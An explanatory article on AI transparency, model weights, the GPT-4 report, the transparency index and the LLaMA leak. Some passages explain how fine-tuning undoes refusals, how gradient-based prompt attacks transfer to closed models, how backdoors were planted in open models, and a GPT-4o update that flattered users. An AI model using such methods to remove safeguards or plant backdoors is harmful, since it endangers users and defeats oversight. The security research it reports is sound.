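# Calls for mandatory AI transparency in 2023, and why no law required developers to disclose model weights

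## Model weights and the other things a developer can disclose

In 2023 legislators, researchers and AI companies called for binding rules on the most powerful AI models. Their most widely shared demand was transparency about the models' training data, test results and security, and about the risks developers knew of. They did not ask developers to publish the models themselves, and the major rules that followed did not require it.

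The rules concern foundation models, which developers train on broad data and which they or others then adapt to many tasks, such as answering questions or writing software. A frontier model is a foundation model that is among the most capable of its time. A finished model consists of a modest amount of code and a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Together, the code and weights determine how the model responds to any input.

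### How training produces weights

A language model is in effect a very long formula. The code sets the form of the calculation, called the architecture. The program converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are the multipliers in this formula. They start as random values, so an untrained model produces meaningless text.

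During training the program takes a passage of text and compares the model's prediction with the fragment that actually comes next. It measures the error, usually as −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct fragment. A p of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a p of 0.01 gives about 4.6. For each weight w the program then calculates how the error E would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step the other way:

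new w = old w − η × (∂E/∂w)

Here η is the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of fragments. Later rounds of training, on smaller sets of examples, teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. These rounds also change the weights, so anyone who can change the weights again can undo the refusals.

*Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, compares the code to a building's blueprint and the weights to the furniture that determines how people use the rooms. The comparison understates the value of the weights, because training is the most expensive part of building a model, as the research group Convergence Analysis notes in its 2024 review of AI regulation, and a person who receives the weights avoids that expense.

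The file is also easy to carry. *Fine Tuning LLM for Enterprise* (2024) gives the usual rule of thumb for storage: 4 bytes per weight at 32-bit precision, 2 bytes at 16-bit, 1 byte at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit. Take a model with 65 billion weights, or parameters, the size of the largest version of LLaMA, the Meta model that leaked in 2023. At 2 bytes each:

65,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 130,000,000,000 bytes = 130 GB

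An ordinary portable drive holds several times as much. Running the model takes more equipment than storing it, because the weights have to sit in the memory of graphics processors. For a slightly larger model of 70 billion parameters, *A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) puts the need at 140 GB, or at least six consumer graphics cards with 24 GB each. Users can reduce this by rounding the weights. *ModuLoRA* (2023) reports storing each weight of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA in 2 bits and fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small dataset) in 21.8 GB of memory, which fits on one such card. Without the rounding, the same job took 360.4 GB. These measurements used short texts, one at a time, so heavier use needs more memory.

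### Holding the weights and using an API

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers. Customers use these closed models through an application programming interface (API), which takes their inputs and returns the model's outputs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models: more people have access, users can customise the model more deeply, they can run and adapt it on their own machines, the developer cannot withdraw it, and the developer does not see how people use it.

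The operator of an API can check who its customers are, look for misuse in the traffic and close accounts, but a developer receives no data from a model running on someone else's private computer. An API customer sees only what the developer chooses to return, while someone who has the weights can record every intermediate value in the calculation, change some of them and run the model again. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 model with making independent safety research possible on a system close to the frontier.

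Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model without permission. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and a holder can switch off any separate filter the developer ships with the model. They illustrate the developer's loss of control with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because it has no reliable way to reach the copies.

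Clever prompts can also draw harmful output from closed models, and some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, which researchers have used to weaken safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats safeguards as easier to remove from open-weight models, but adds that many users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove them; its concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models at home, found members who valued control over their data and a model that stays the same unless they change it. They also saw the ability to remove restrictions, which critics often describe as a risk, as a benefit.

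### What a developer can disclose, and to whom

Publishing the weights is only one of many disclosures open to a developer. Most of the others leave the weights where they are.

| Item | What it consists of | Possible recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Architecture, size, intended uses, known limits, record of changes | Public; regulator; business customers who build products on the model |
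| Training-data summary | Main sources, amount, languages, methods of collection and filtering | Public, including copyright holders; regulator |
| Test results | Measured capabilities and risks, with or without the means to repeat the tests | Public; regulator; business customers; researchers |
| Security measures | Steps against theft or unauthorised release of the weights | Regulator in detail; public in outline |
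| API access | The model's outputs, without the weights | Public; business customers; researchers, sometimes with free credits |
| Deeper access | Early versions, versions without safeguards, or internal values, on agreed terms | Vetted researchers; government testers |
| Weights | The model itself | Public, by download; a regulator or chosen researchers, in confidence |
| Training code and data | The means of rebuilding or closely studying the model | Public; researchers or a regulator, in confidence |

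Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what is disclosed. A regulator can use a detailed description of a server's security to judge it, but publishing the same description would help a thief. Copyright holders need to know what went into the training data, while a business customer who wants to know where the model fails has less use for that information.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a list of this sort, with 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself and its use after release. Open weights earn one point, and telling the public how the company prevents theft of its weights earns another. The average score was about 41. No company disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether a high test score reflects ability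 or memorization.

A developer that releases its model's weights can still document the model less fully than one that withholds them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, let anyone download R1. Averaged across the index's main topics, it satisfied 33% of the indicators, with 17% for how it acquired its data and 0% for usage data and for monitoring after release. Writer, an American company that sells to businesses, offered its Palmyra X5 model only through an API and averaged 69%. It disclosed the computing power and energy used in training, and what the model cost to build. Part of the gap reflects effort, since Writer prepared its own report while the researchers assembled DeepSeek's from public material, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

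DeepSeek is not an isolated case. Nobel and colleagues record that Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral declined to describe the training of Mistral 7B, whose weights the company had released, "due to the highly competitive nature of the field". Across the whole index, the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the summary page for the same study, places three of those five (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) in the bottom half of the ranking. The high average for open developers comes largely from IBM and AI21 Labs.

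### Open-weight and open-source

Companies often call models like these "open source", a term from ordinary software, where it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute a program's source code. A file of weights does not offer the same thing, because nobody can tell from it how the developer made the model.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot share but must still describe that data. Most well-known open models do not meet this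 standard. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, list Llama, Mixtral and Granite among the many that do not comply. Meta withholds Llama's training data and code, and its licence bars some uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to apply for separate terms.

A definition that so few models meet is of limited help in sorting the rest. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) therefore set out four grades in a non-binding document that they approved in Paris on 29 May 2026. The grades depend on five elements: restrictions on use, weights, the code for running the model, the code for training it, and the training data. From least to most open they are:

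- Weights Available AI: weights and running code, under a licence that restricts use
- Open Weights AI: the same material, under a true open-source licence
- Open Source AI: training code as well, and the training data unless sharing them is legally or technically impossible
- Open Source AI with Open Data: everything, including the full training data

The ministers set a stricter standard for data than the Open Source Initiative, which helped to draft the text. The Initiative's own definition accepts a full description of the data, while the G7's accepts a description only where the developer cannot share the data itself. Few models reach the top two grades under either definition. For *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, the analyst firm RedMonk sorted 68 models and counted 28 as closed, 20 as Weights Available, 20 as Open Weights and none as open source. OLMo, from the research institute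 AI2, and Pythia, from the group EleutherAI, come with weights, code and data, but RedMonk left them out of the sample as not competitive with the rest. Some models can still be hard to classify. Wan and colleagues credit IBM with releasing training code for its Granite model, but RedMonk finds that IBM has published the method without the code.

People commonly use "open-weight" for both of the lower grades, whatever the licence. The licence determines what a user may lawfully do, but it can't prevent other uses once the weights have been downloaded, so the download matters more for safety.

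### Four different duties

An AI transparency law could impose four different duties concerning model weights, which people often confuse in public debate. Suppose a company keeps the 130 GB file from the earlier example private. A duty to publish would require the company to put the file where anyone can copy it. A duty to hand the weights to a regulator would require it to give a copy to one public agency only. A duty to report would require it to disclose information about the model, such as test results or a summary of the data, but not the file itself. A duty to protect would require it to guard the file against thieves and careless employees, but would not by itself give outsiders any information.

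A company cannot both publish its model weights and keep them secret, but it can meet reporting requirements either way. Giving the weights to a regulator creates a second copy, which is only as secure as the regulator's protection of it. Most official testing does not require this. Nobel and colleagues write that OpenAI makes weights accessible to the UK AI Safety Institute, but they cite a report on tests of a model before its release, and testers can run a model without having its weights.

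Keeping weights secret has commercial value because copyright may not cover them. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation describes weights as "basically data". Without copyright, a developer would have to rely on trade-secret law, which protects only what its owner has kept secret. A duty to publish the weights would end that protection as soon as they were released.

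Two other kinds of rule can look like a duty to publish weights, and the first is an incentive to publish them. Under the draft text of the European Union's AI Act, as Convergence Analysis explains it, developers who release their weights and certain information under a free licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still provide a summary of their training data. A developer who keeps the weights private must complete the extra documentation but breaks no rule.

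Governments can also restrict the release of weights. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, examined when the government should do so. In its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), NTIA concluded that the evidence did not settle whether restrictions were warranted, and it left developers free to publish weights for now. It also recommended that the government encourage standards and, where appropriate, compel audits and disclosures, including for models whose weights remain private.

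## OpenAI's GPT-4 report and the case for withholding

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 through its paid ChatGPT service and an API, but did not release the weights. The accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains many measurements of the model's capabilities but very little about how OpenAI built it.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it kept back

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile of test takers. GPT-3.5, the earlier model, scored 213, around the 10th percentile. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also published poor results. GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming and earned 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature.

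OpenAI also attached a system card, a document describing a model's risks and the developer's steps to reduce them. It covered subjects including bias, disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, and described how experts had tried to get the model to produce harmful output. Two US senators soon compared this documentation with what Meta had published about LLaMA.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 is a Transformer (the design behind most large language models), that it was trained on public and licensed data, and that human ratings of its answers guided a later round of training. OpenAI gave no further details about the model's architecture or size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset or the training method. It did not list the weights among these withheld details or argue separately for keeping them private, which is the default for a company that sells a model through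 an API.

Even the part of the report about training leaves out the figure that a rival would most want. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final error from much smaller training runs, which used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing. It fitted this formula to them:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the model's error on text outside its training data, C is the amount of computing, and c is the error that no amount of computing removes. The exponent b is negative, so the rest of the error shrinks as C grows. If b were −0.05, for example, ten times as much computing would cut that part of the error by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). The prediction for GPT-4 proved accurate. But OpenAI's graph sets GPT-4's computing at 1, so readers can see how small the test runs were relative to GPT-4 but not how much computing any of them used.

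OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons, but did not say which reason applied to each detail it withheld. It said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the secrecy was mainly due to competition, because OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its work quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). He expected safety to become an important reason later, once models were capable enough to do serious harm. Kahn also quoted Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, who complained that the 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set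 and that the "Open" in OpenAI's name no longer applied. Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued OpenAI, has said he chose the name because he wanted the laboratory to publish all its research.

### What a competitor would gain

Published costs for two smaller models give an idea of what each kind of information is worth. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM and Writer, of the 13 companies in their 2025 study, disclosed what their main model had cost to build. IBM estimated $10 million for a Granite model with 8 billion weights:

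- $4 million for processing data
- $2 million for hyperparameter searches, which are trials of settings such as the step size η
- $2 million for the final run of the main training stage
- $2 million for later training and the experiments that went with it

A competitor who received the weights would avoid the whole $10 million. One who received a full written method would avoid the $2 million of searches and some of the later experiments, but would still have to prepare the data and pay for the training. Writer spent about $6 million on computing and $1.5 million on research and development, so a written method would similarly have saved a competitor roughly a fifth of the total. Stanford CRFM put GPT-4's cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than either of these models, and the proportions may be different at that scale.

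A description of the architecture saves a competitor from testing designs that don't work, and the amount of computing shows it how much it would need to spend to reach a similar result. A company that wants to hide the amount of computing also has a reason to hide its energy use, since anyone who knows the energy use and the type of chip can estimate the computing. This may be why OpenAI would not give Fortune details that look harmless, such as a carbon footprint.

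Ryan Lowe of OpenAI told Kahn that feedback from ChatGPT's users had helped to refine GPT-4. A competitor that read about the technique might still lack those users, but it could get the benefit of their feedback by obtaining the weights, which already contain its effect.

The commercial reason is therefore strongest for the weights and weaker for the method. It also weakens with time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that open models lag the closed leaders by about four months on average. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the leaders in this market keep their methods secret, so the estimate doesn't show how quickly rivals would catch up if those methods were published. Still, a lead measured in months would be a much better reason to delay publishing a method than to never publish it.

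Wan and colleagues suggest two further motives for withholding information, neither of which OpenAI gave in 2023. A company that lists its training data may help copyright owners, who are suing several developers; Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Publishing the results of risk tests can also help customers who later sue over harm. These explanations concern the industry in 2025, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much they influenced its decision about GPT-4.

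### Which items the safety reason covers

The safety argument for withholding applies most directly to weights, because anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards. OpenAI later published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so its position depends on the model.

The argument for withholding architecture and training methods is less direct. Because a training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the instructions would be useful to large companies and governments but of little use to an individual criminal. The danger is that more of these companies and governments would build powerful models sooner, perhaps with less care. Sutskever described this concern when he spoke of limiting information about how future models were made. It becomes more serious as computing gets cheaper.

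Secrecy about training data can make a model less safe. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who examined widely used public datasets and found hateful material and images of child sexual abuse that others had overlooked. They could do so only because they had the data. Auditors who can see a dataset can also look for text that someone planted on the internet to make a model misbehave.

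A detailed account of security does not necessarily help thieves. Eight of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues studied publicly described how they guard their model weights. Anthropic and Google were among them, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers believe that describing security measures at the level of detail they ask for weakens protection little, if at all.

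### What an API does not let outsiders check

The exam scores in the GPT-4 report may partly reflect memorization, and readers have to trust OpenAI's account of how much. OpenAI wrote that a minority of the exam questions had appeared in the training data, and that it had retested GPT-4 without them and reported the lower of the two scores. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, another collection of tests, had been included in the data by accident, so it left those results out. These precautions were sensible, but nobody could repeat them without the dataset. An API customer can give GPT-4 the same exam and get the same score, but can't tell from this how much of the score comes from memorization.

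Casper, Kolt and colleagues make the general case against relying on an API. They distinguish five kinds of access by the tests each allows.

| Access | What the auditor can use | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input | Standard test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
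| De facto white-box | Any procedure on the model, run without copying the weights | Gradient-based attacks, study of internal values, fine-tuning |
| White-box | The weights themselves | The same tests, with the ability to copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, data, documents and the developer's own findings | Checks of the data and of the developer's methods |

A gradient-based attack uses the same kind of calculation as training, but changes the input instead of the weights. The attacker calculates how small changes to the input would affect the chance of a harmful answer, then pursues those most likely to increase it. Text requires extra steps because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but the calculation still helps the attacker choose which substitutions to try first. An auditor with only API access can't do this calculation and has to guess which substitutions to try.

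The resulting prompts often look like nonsense that a person would be unlikely to think of. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on an open-source model, then tried them on the closed ones. Outside testing of closed models thus depended partly on open ones.

Casper and colleagues also point out that black-box tests can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. In their example, an auditor could ask a model thousands of questions without finding that it flatters users' political views, yet the next question might produce flattery. With access to the model's internal values, the auditor could train a simple program to detect whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program failed, this would be stronger evidence that the model would not adjust its answers, because it would lack the information needed to do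 so.

Fine-tuning reveals dangerous abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can find out which of these abilities a thief or a later customer could recover.

Developers have answered that they can demonstrate performance without such access. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing more carefully. It treats such testing as the minimum an informative audit requires and lists four advantages: it yields evidence about the actual system, works whatever the model's internal design, is easy for auditors to repeat, and carries less risk of a leak.

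The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since a minimum can be necessary without being enough. Black-box tests work well for questions about ordinary behaviour, such as how often a model gives wrong answers on tax law. They are much weaker for rare and very harmful failures, the concern that developers of frontier models give as a reason for secrecy.

### Access for auditors without publication

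Deeper audits do not require a company to publish its weights. In the table above, auditors with de facto white-box access can run all the same tests as auditors with white-box access, who can also copy the model. A company could therefore allow nearly every useful test while keeping the weights on its own machines. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard.

One is a specially built API that runs an auditor's procedures on the model and returns the results. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 already worked roughly like this, since it changed the weights on a customer's behalf without handing them over. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock model and submit them for use on the real one. However, an auditor who obtains enough products of the weights and their input values may be able to work out the weights themselves. The researchers say that how to design a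 system that is both flexible and secure is an open problem.

A company can also bring auditors to its premises to work directly with the model in a secure room. On-site access gives auditors more freedom than an API and makes it harder to take the weights away, though it costs more. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly inspects nuclear facilities on site.

Finally, contracts and laws can bind the auditors. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under non-disclosure agreements, and American law forbids them from having conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor bound this way might be less of a risk than an employee, since researchers regularly move between AI companies and take their knowledge with them. They concede that without outside legal rules, it is unclear whether companies could hold visiting auditors to the same standard as staff.

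These proposals answer most of the safety objection to audits and much of the commercial one, but they give companies no reason to adopt them. When the paper appeared in 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models had, as far as the public knew, received only black-box access and limited documentation such as model cards. OpenAI had promised independent auditing without specifying a level of access or a date.

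### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Seven months after the GPT-4 report, researchers at Stanford's CRFM, MIT and Princeton published the first edition of the index. They scored ten companies on 100 indicators in the same three areas as the 2025 edition (resources, the model and its use). The researchers gathered public information on each company's main model, then let the companies contest the results, and eight did.

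The average score was 37 out of 100. Meta came first with 54 for Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download, and Amazon came last with 12. OpenAI scored 48 for GPT-4, the highest result for a closed model. It earned every point for describing the model's capabilities, but 20% of the points for data and 14% for computing. This matches what OpenAI had chosen to include in its report. On average, developers that released weights earned 53% of the points for resources, and closed developers earned 9%.

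The researchers have published two more editions.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that prepared their own report | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| OpenAI's score | 48 | 49 | 35 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records that disclosure improved in every area, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of this improvement came about because the researchers now asked companies to fill in a report and counted whatever they put in it.

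The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and made several of the rest stricter. They also added companies that disclose little, such as xAI. The 17-point drop therefore does not show that companies cut their disclosure by that much. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), rightly warned its readers to treat the comparison with care.

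Other evidence suggests that developers did become less willing to disclose. The researchers approached 23 companies in 2025, and only seven agreed to prepare a report, half as many as the year before. One company that refused said its team was too busy, and another said such transparency did not suit a company with business customers. AI21 Labs, which had the third-highest score, disclosed its model's computing, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), an account of Stanford's yearly survey of AI, reports that the models tracked in 2025 were most commonly released through an API and that developers rarely shared training code.

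OpenAI's pattern from 2023 also continued. For its o3 model, the company scored 0% on computing, data properties and basic model information, but 60% on risks and 80% on safeguards.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to their own priorities and plays down industry-wide incentives. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but it is weak evidence of what a company at the frontier could publish without losing its lead. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which have reason to demand details before they build on a model. The companies thought to use the most computing also disclosed the least about it.

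Releasing a model's weights earns only one point, so a company could in principle score 99 while keeping them secret. Publishing the terms of use also earns one point, and every company does that. This scoring suits an index of information, but the total is a poor guide to how far outsiders can examine a model for themselves.

The index also cannot establish whether a company's statements are true, because the scorers judge whether a disclosure is specific enough to earn the point and have no access to the servers or records behind it. A high score does not mean that a model is safe. The index counts only public information, so a company that gave a government its full test results in confidence would earn no points for them.

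## The LLaMA leak and the risks of released weights

On 24 February 2023, a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. It offered the files only to approved researchers, a middle course between publishing the models and keeping them private. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta argued that few researchers had the equipment to train or run large models, and that this held back work on bias, toxic output and false statements. Academics, officials, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply, and Meta decided each case separately. The licence barred commercial use.

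The arrangement lasted only days before a member of the message board 4chan posted the full model on BitTorrent, a network with no central server to shut down because people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

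Meta also sent takedown requests. GitHub, a site for sharing code, told one user that Meta had complained of copyright infringement, and the user's page went offline. It is uncertain whether copyright covers weights, and even if it does, a takedown request works only if the website's operator complies.

Research-only release is fragile because every approved recipient has a complete copy. If each of N recipients has an independent chance p of passing the file on, the chance that at least one does so is:

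1 − (1 − p)^N

If each recipient has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, a leak is 63% likely with 1,000 recipients and 95% likely with 3,000. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access, though it did not approve them all. Careful vetting lowers the risk from each recipient, but a programme large enough to help many researchers will probably lead to a leak eventually.

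### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They put "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread.

The senators accepted several arguments for open models. They wrote that access to a full model allows research and testing that are harder with closed systems such as GPT-4, and that a larger community can find and fix more flaws. They also worried that without open models, a few companies might dominate the field. They preferred closed models only at the current stage of the technology, because the developer can update a central model and respond to abuse. They acknowledged that people had misused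 ChatGPT, a closed product, for malware, phishing and fraud.

The senators' first complaint was that Meta had done little to prevent misuse of LLaMA. When asked to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. This supports the senators' view, though the comparison is not quite fair, since Meta had released LLaMA as a general base for research, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests. Training LLaMA to refuse them too would have helped only until someone with the weights undid that training.

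The senators also complained about Meta's documentation. Apart from measurements of bias, they found few details of how Meta had tested LLaMA or tried to prevent abuse, and they contrasted this with OpenAI's much fuller account of GPT-4. They therefore judged OpenAI to be more transparent, even though it withheld its weights. This was consistent with their treatment of transparency throughout as information about risks.

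The senators offered little evidence of actual harm from LLaMA. They mentioned people who used it to write Tinder profiles, and Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built on LLaMA and soon withdrew because of its false and troubling answers. Their more serious examples came from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that people had used to make sexual images of real women. They wrote that such deepfakes feature women 96% of the time, but according to the headline of the article they cited, 96% is the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.

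They asked Meta nine questions, with answers due by 15 June, about:

1. any risk assessment before the release, the number and vetting of approved researchers, and the safeguards against wider distribution
2. steps since the leak to limit damage and track copies, including takedown notices
3. steps in training to prevent later abuse
4. changes to Meta's policy on sharing models
5. alternatives such as an API or a restricted environment run by Meta
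6. rules for keeping some models private, for example because of their capability or size
7. its general method of assessing a release, and whether it could publish something like GPT-4's system card
8. any use of customers' data to train LLaMA
9. the use of customers' data in its AI research generally

In these questions, the senators sought information about risks and data, and did not ask Meta to release more of the model. The fifth and sixth questions suggest that they wanted Meta to restrict access to future weights more tightly. They treated the spread of the weights as a harm that Meta had to explain.

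The letter set no penalty for failing to reply, and Meta declined to discuss it with VentureBeat. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told VentureBeat that the senators were using intimidation to regulate open models without passing a law. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, supported the release of LLaMA because it was smaller and less capable than the leading closed models and not dramatically larger than existing open ones. He preferred to regulate how people use models. He added that withholding LLaMA would have made little difference, because an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since released a better model, Falcon, with 40 billion weights.

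On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 without vetting researchers. The weights were free for research and commercial use, and Meta (2023) argued that this was safer because thousands of outside developers could find and help fix problems. Meta also had a commercial interest. The senators noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's success.

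Meta responded to some of the senators' concerns. It had staff and outside testers attack Llama 2, described the model's known shortcomings, and published a guide to responsible use and a list of prohibited uses. Llama 2 later topped the first Foundation Model Transparency Index. But better documentation did not restore control over the weights, and Meta's list of prohibited uses has little effect on someone who intends to break the law.

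### Why a release cannot be undone

Meta sent takedown requests but could not recall the copies people already had, and no developer of an open-weight model can do so either. Some developers choose a channel that nobody controls. The French company Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent.

Corrections are equally hard to enforce. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer can publish a repaired version of an open model but cannot make anyone use it. A person who wants to exploit the flaw has reason to keep the old version. Software is similar in principle, but most users want the repair, and the developer can usually supply one quickly. Flaws in a model take longer to find and are often difficult to fix.

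Casper and colleagues note that it is hard to estimate either the harm or the benefit of a release because the developer cannot see how people use the copies. Open-weight models are often modified several times in different countries, and it may be unclear who is responsible when one causes damage.

These changes can harm users as well as the public. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, which warned that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on ordinary tasks. A customer who tests only performance will not notice the weakened protections. Researchers at the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in a small open model from Alibaba. When triggered, the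 backdoor exposed a software project's login credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu separately planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise customers to check a cryptographic signature, which shows whether a file is identical to the one the developer published.

Released weights cannot be recalled, but not everyone can run every model unobserved. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in 2026, and according to TechInformed there are 2.8 trillion of them. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 TB, compared with about 33 GB for the largest LLaMA, so most users will have to rent servers to run the model. Companies that host models know which ones they are running, and a developer or government can ask for their help.

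This control weakens as small models improve. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on a number of tests, while taking up about a ninth of the space. An ability that once needed a data centre may later run on a home computer.

### How well safeguards survive

If nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release, the alternative is to release one that is hard to make dangerous. Ordinary refusal training is not enough, because users can undo it by fine-tuning the model, sometimes accidentally and for a harmless purpose.

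A more promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data. A malicious user cannot extract knowledge that a model never learned, and has to train the model on the subject from scratch. Casper and colleagues review several studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. Running one filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

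The results vary a good deal. Another group found a filter ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and developers often publish too little about their filters for anyone to explain the difference. Filtering appears to work better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness. Computer security is particularly difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

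*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports tests of data filtering and circuit-breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins a harmful answer. It calls both safeguards useful but not unbreakable. Casper and colleagues write that someone with enough data and further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this slow and expensive. That could still stop people with little money or skill, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could afford it.

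Claims about durability are also hard to compare. Until recently, each research group chose its own attacks and measure of success, so a defence that survived one paper's tests might have failed another's. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) classes training methods that resist tampering as early-stage and technically demanding.

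The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, reached a similar conclusion when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found that the model might resist hostile prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. But it added that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well it resists such prompts.

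### The argument from marginal risk

Weak safeguards do not by themselves show that releasing weights makes the world more dangerous. A criminal may already have other tools that work as well. Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to that of closed models or existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their policy brief on the subject. Put simply:

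marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk without it

Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors turned this into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst should:

1. name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources
2. describe the risk that exists without open models
3. describe the existing defences
4. give evidence of what open models add
5. consider how easily defences could adapt
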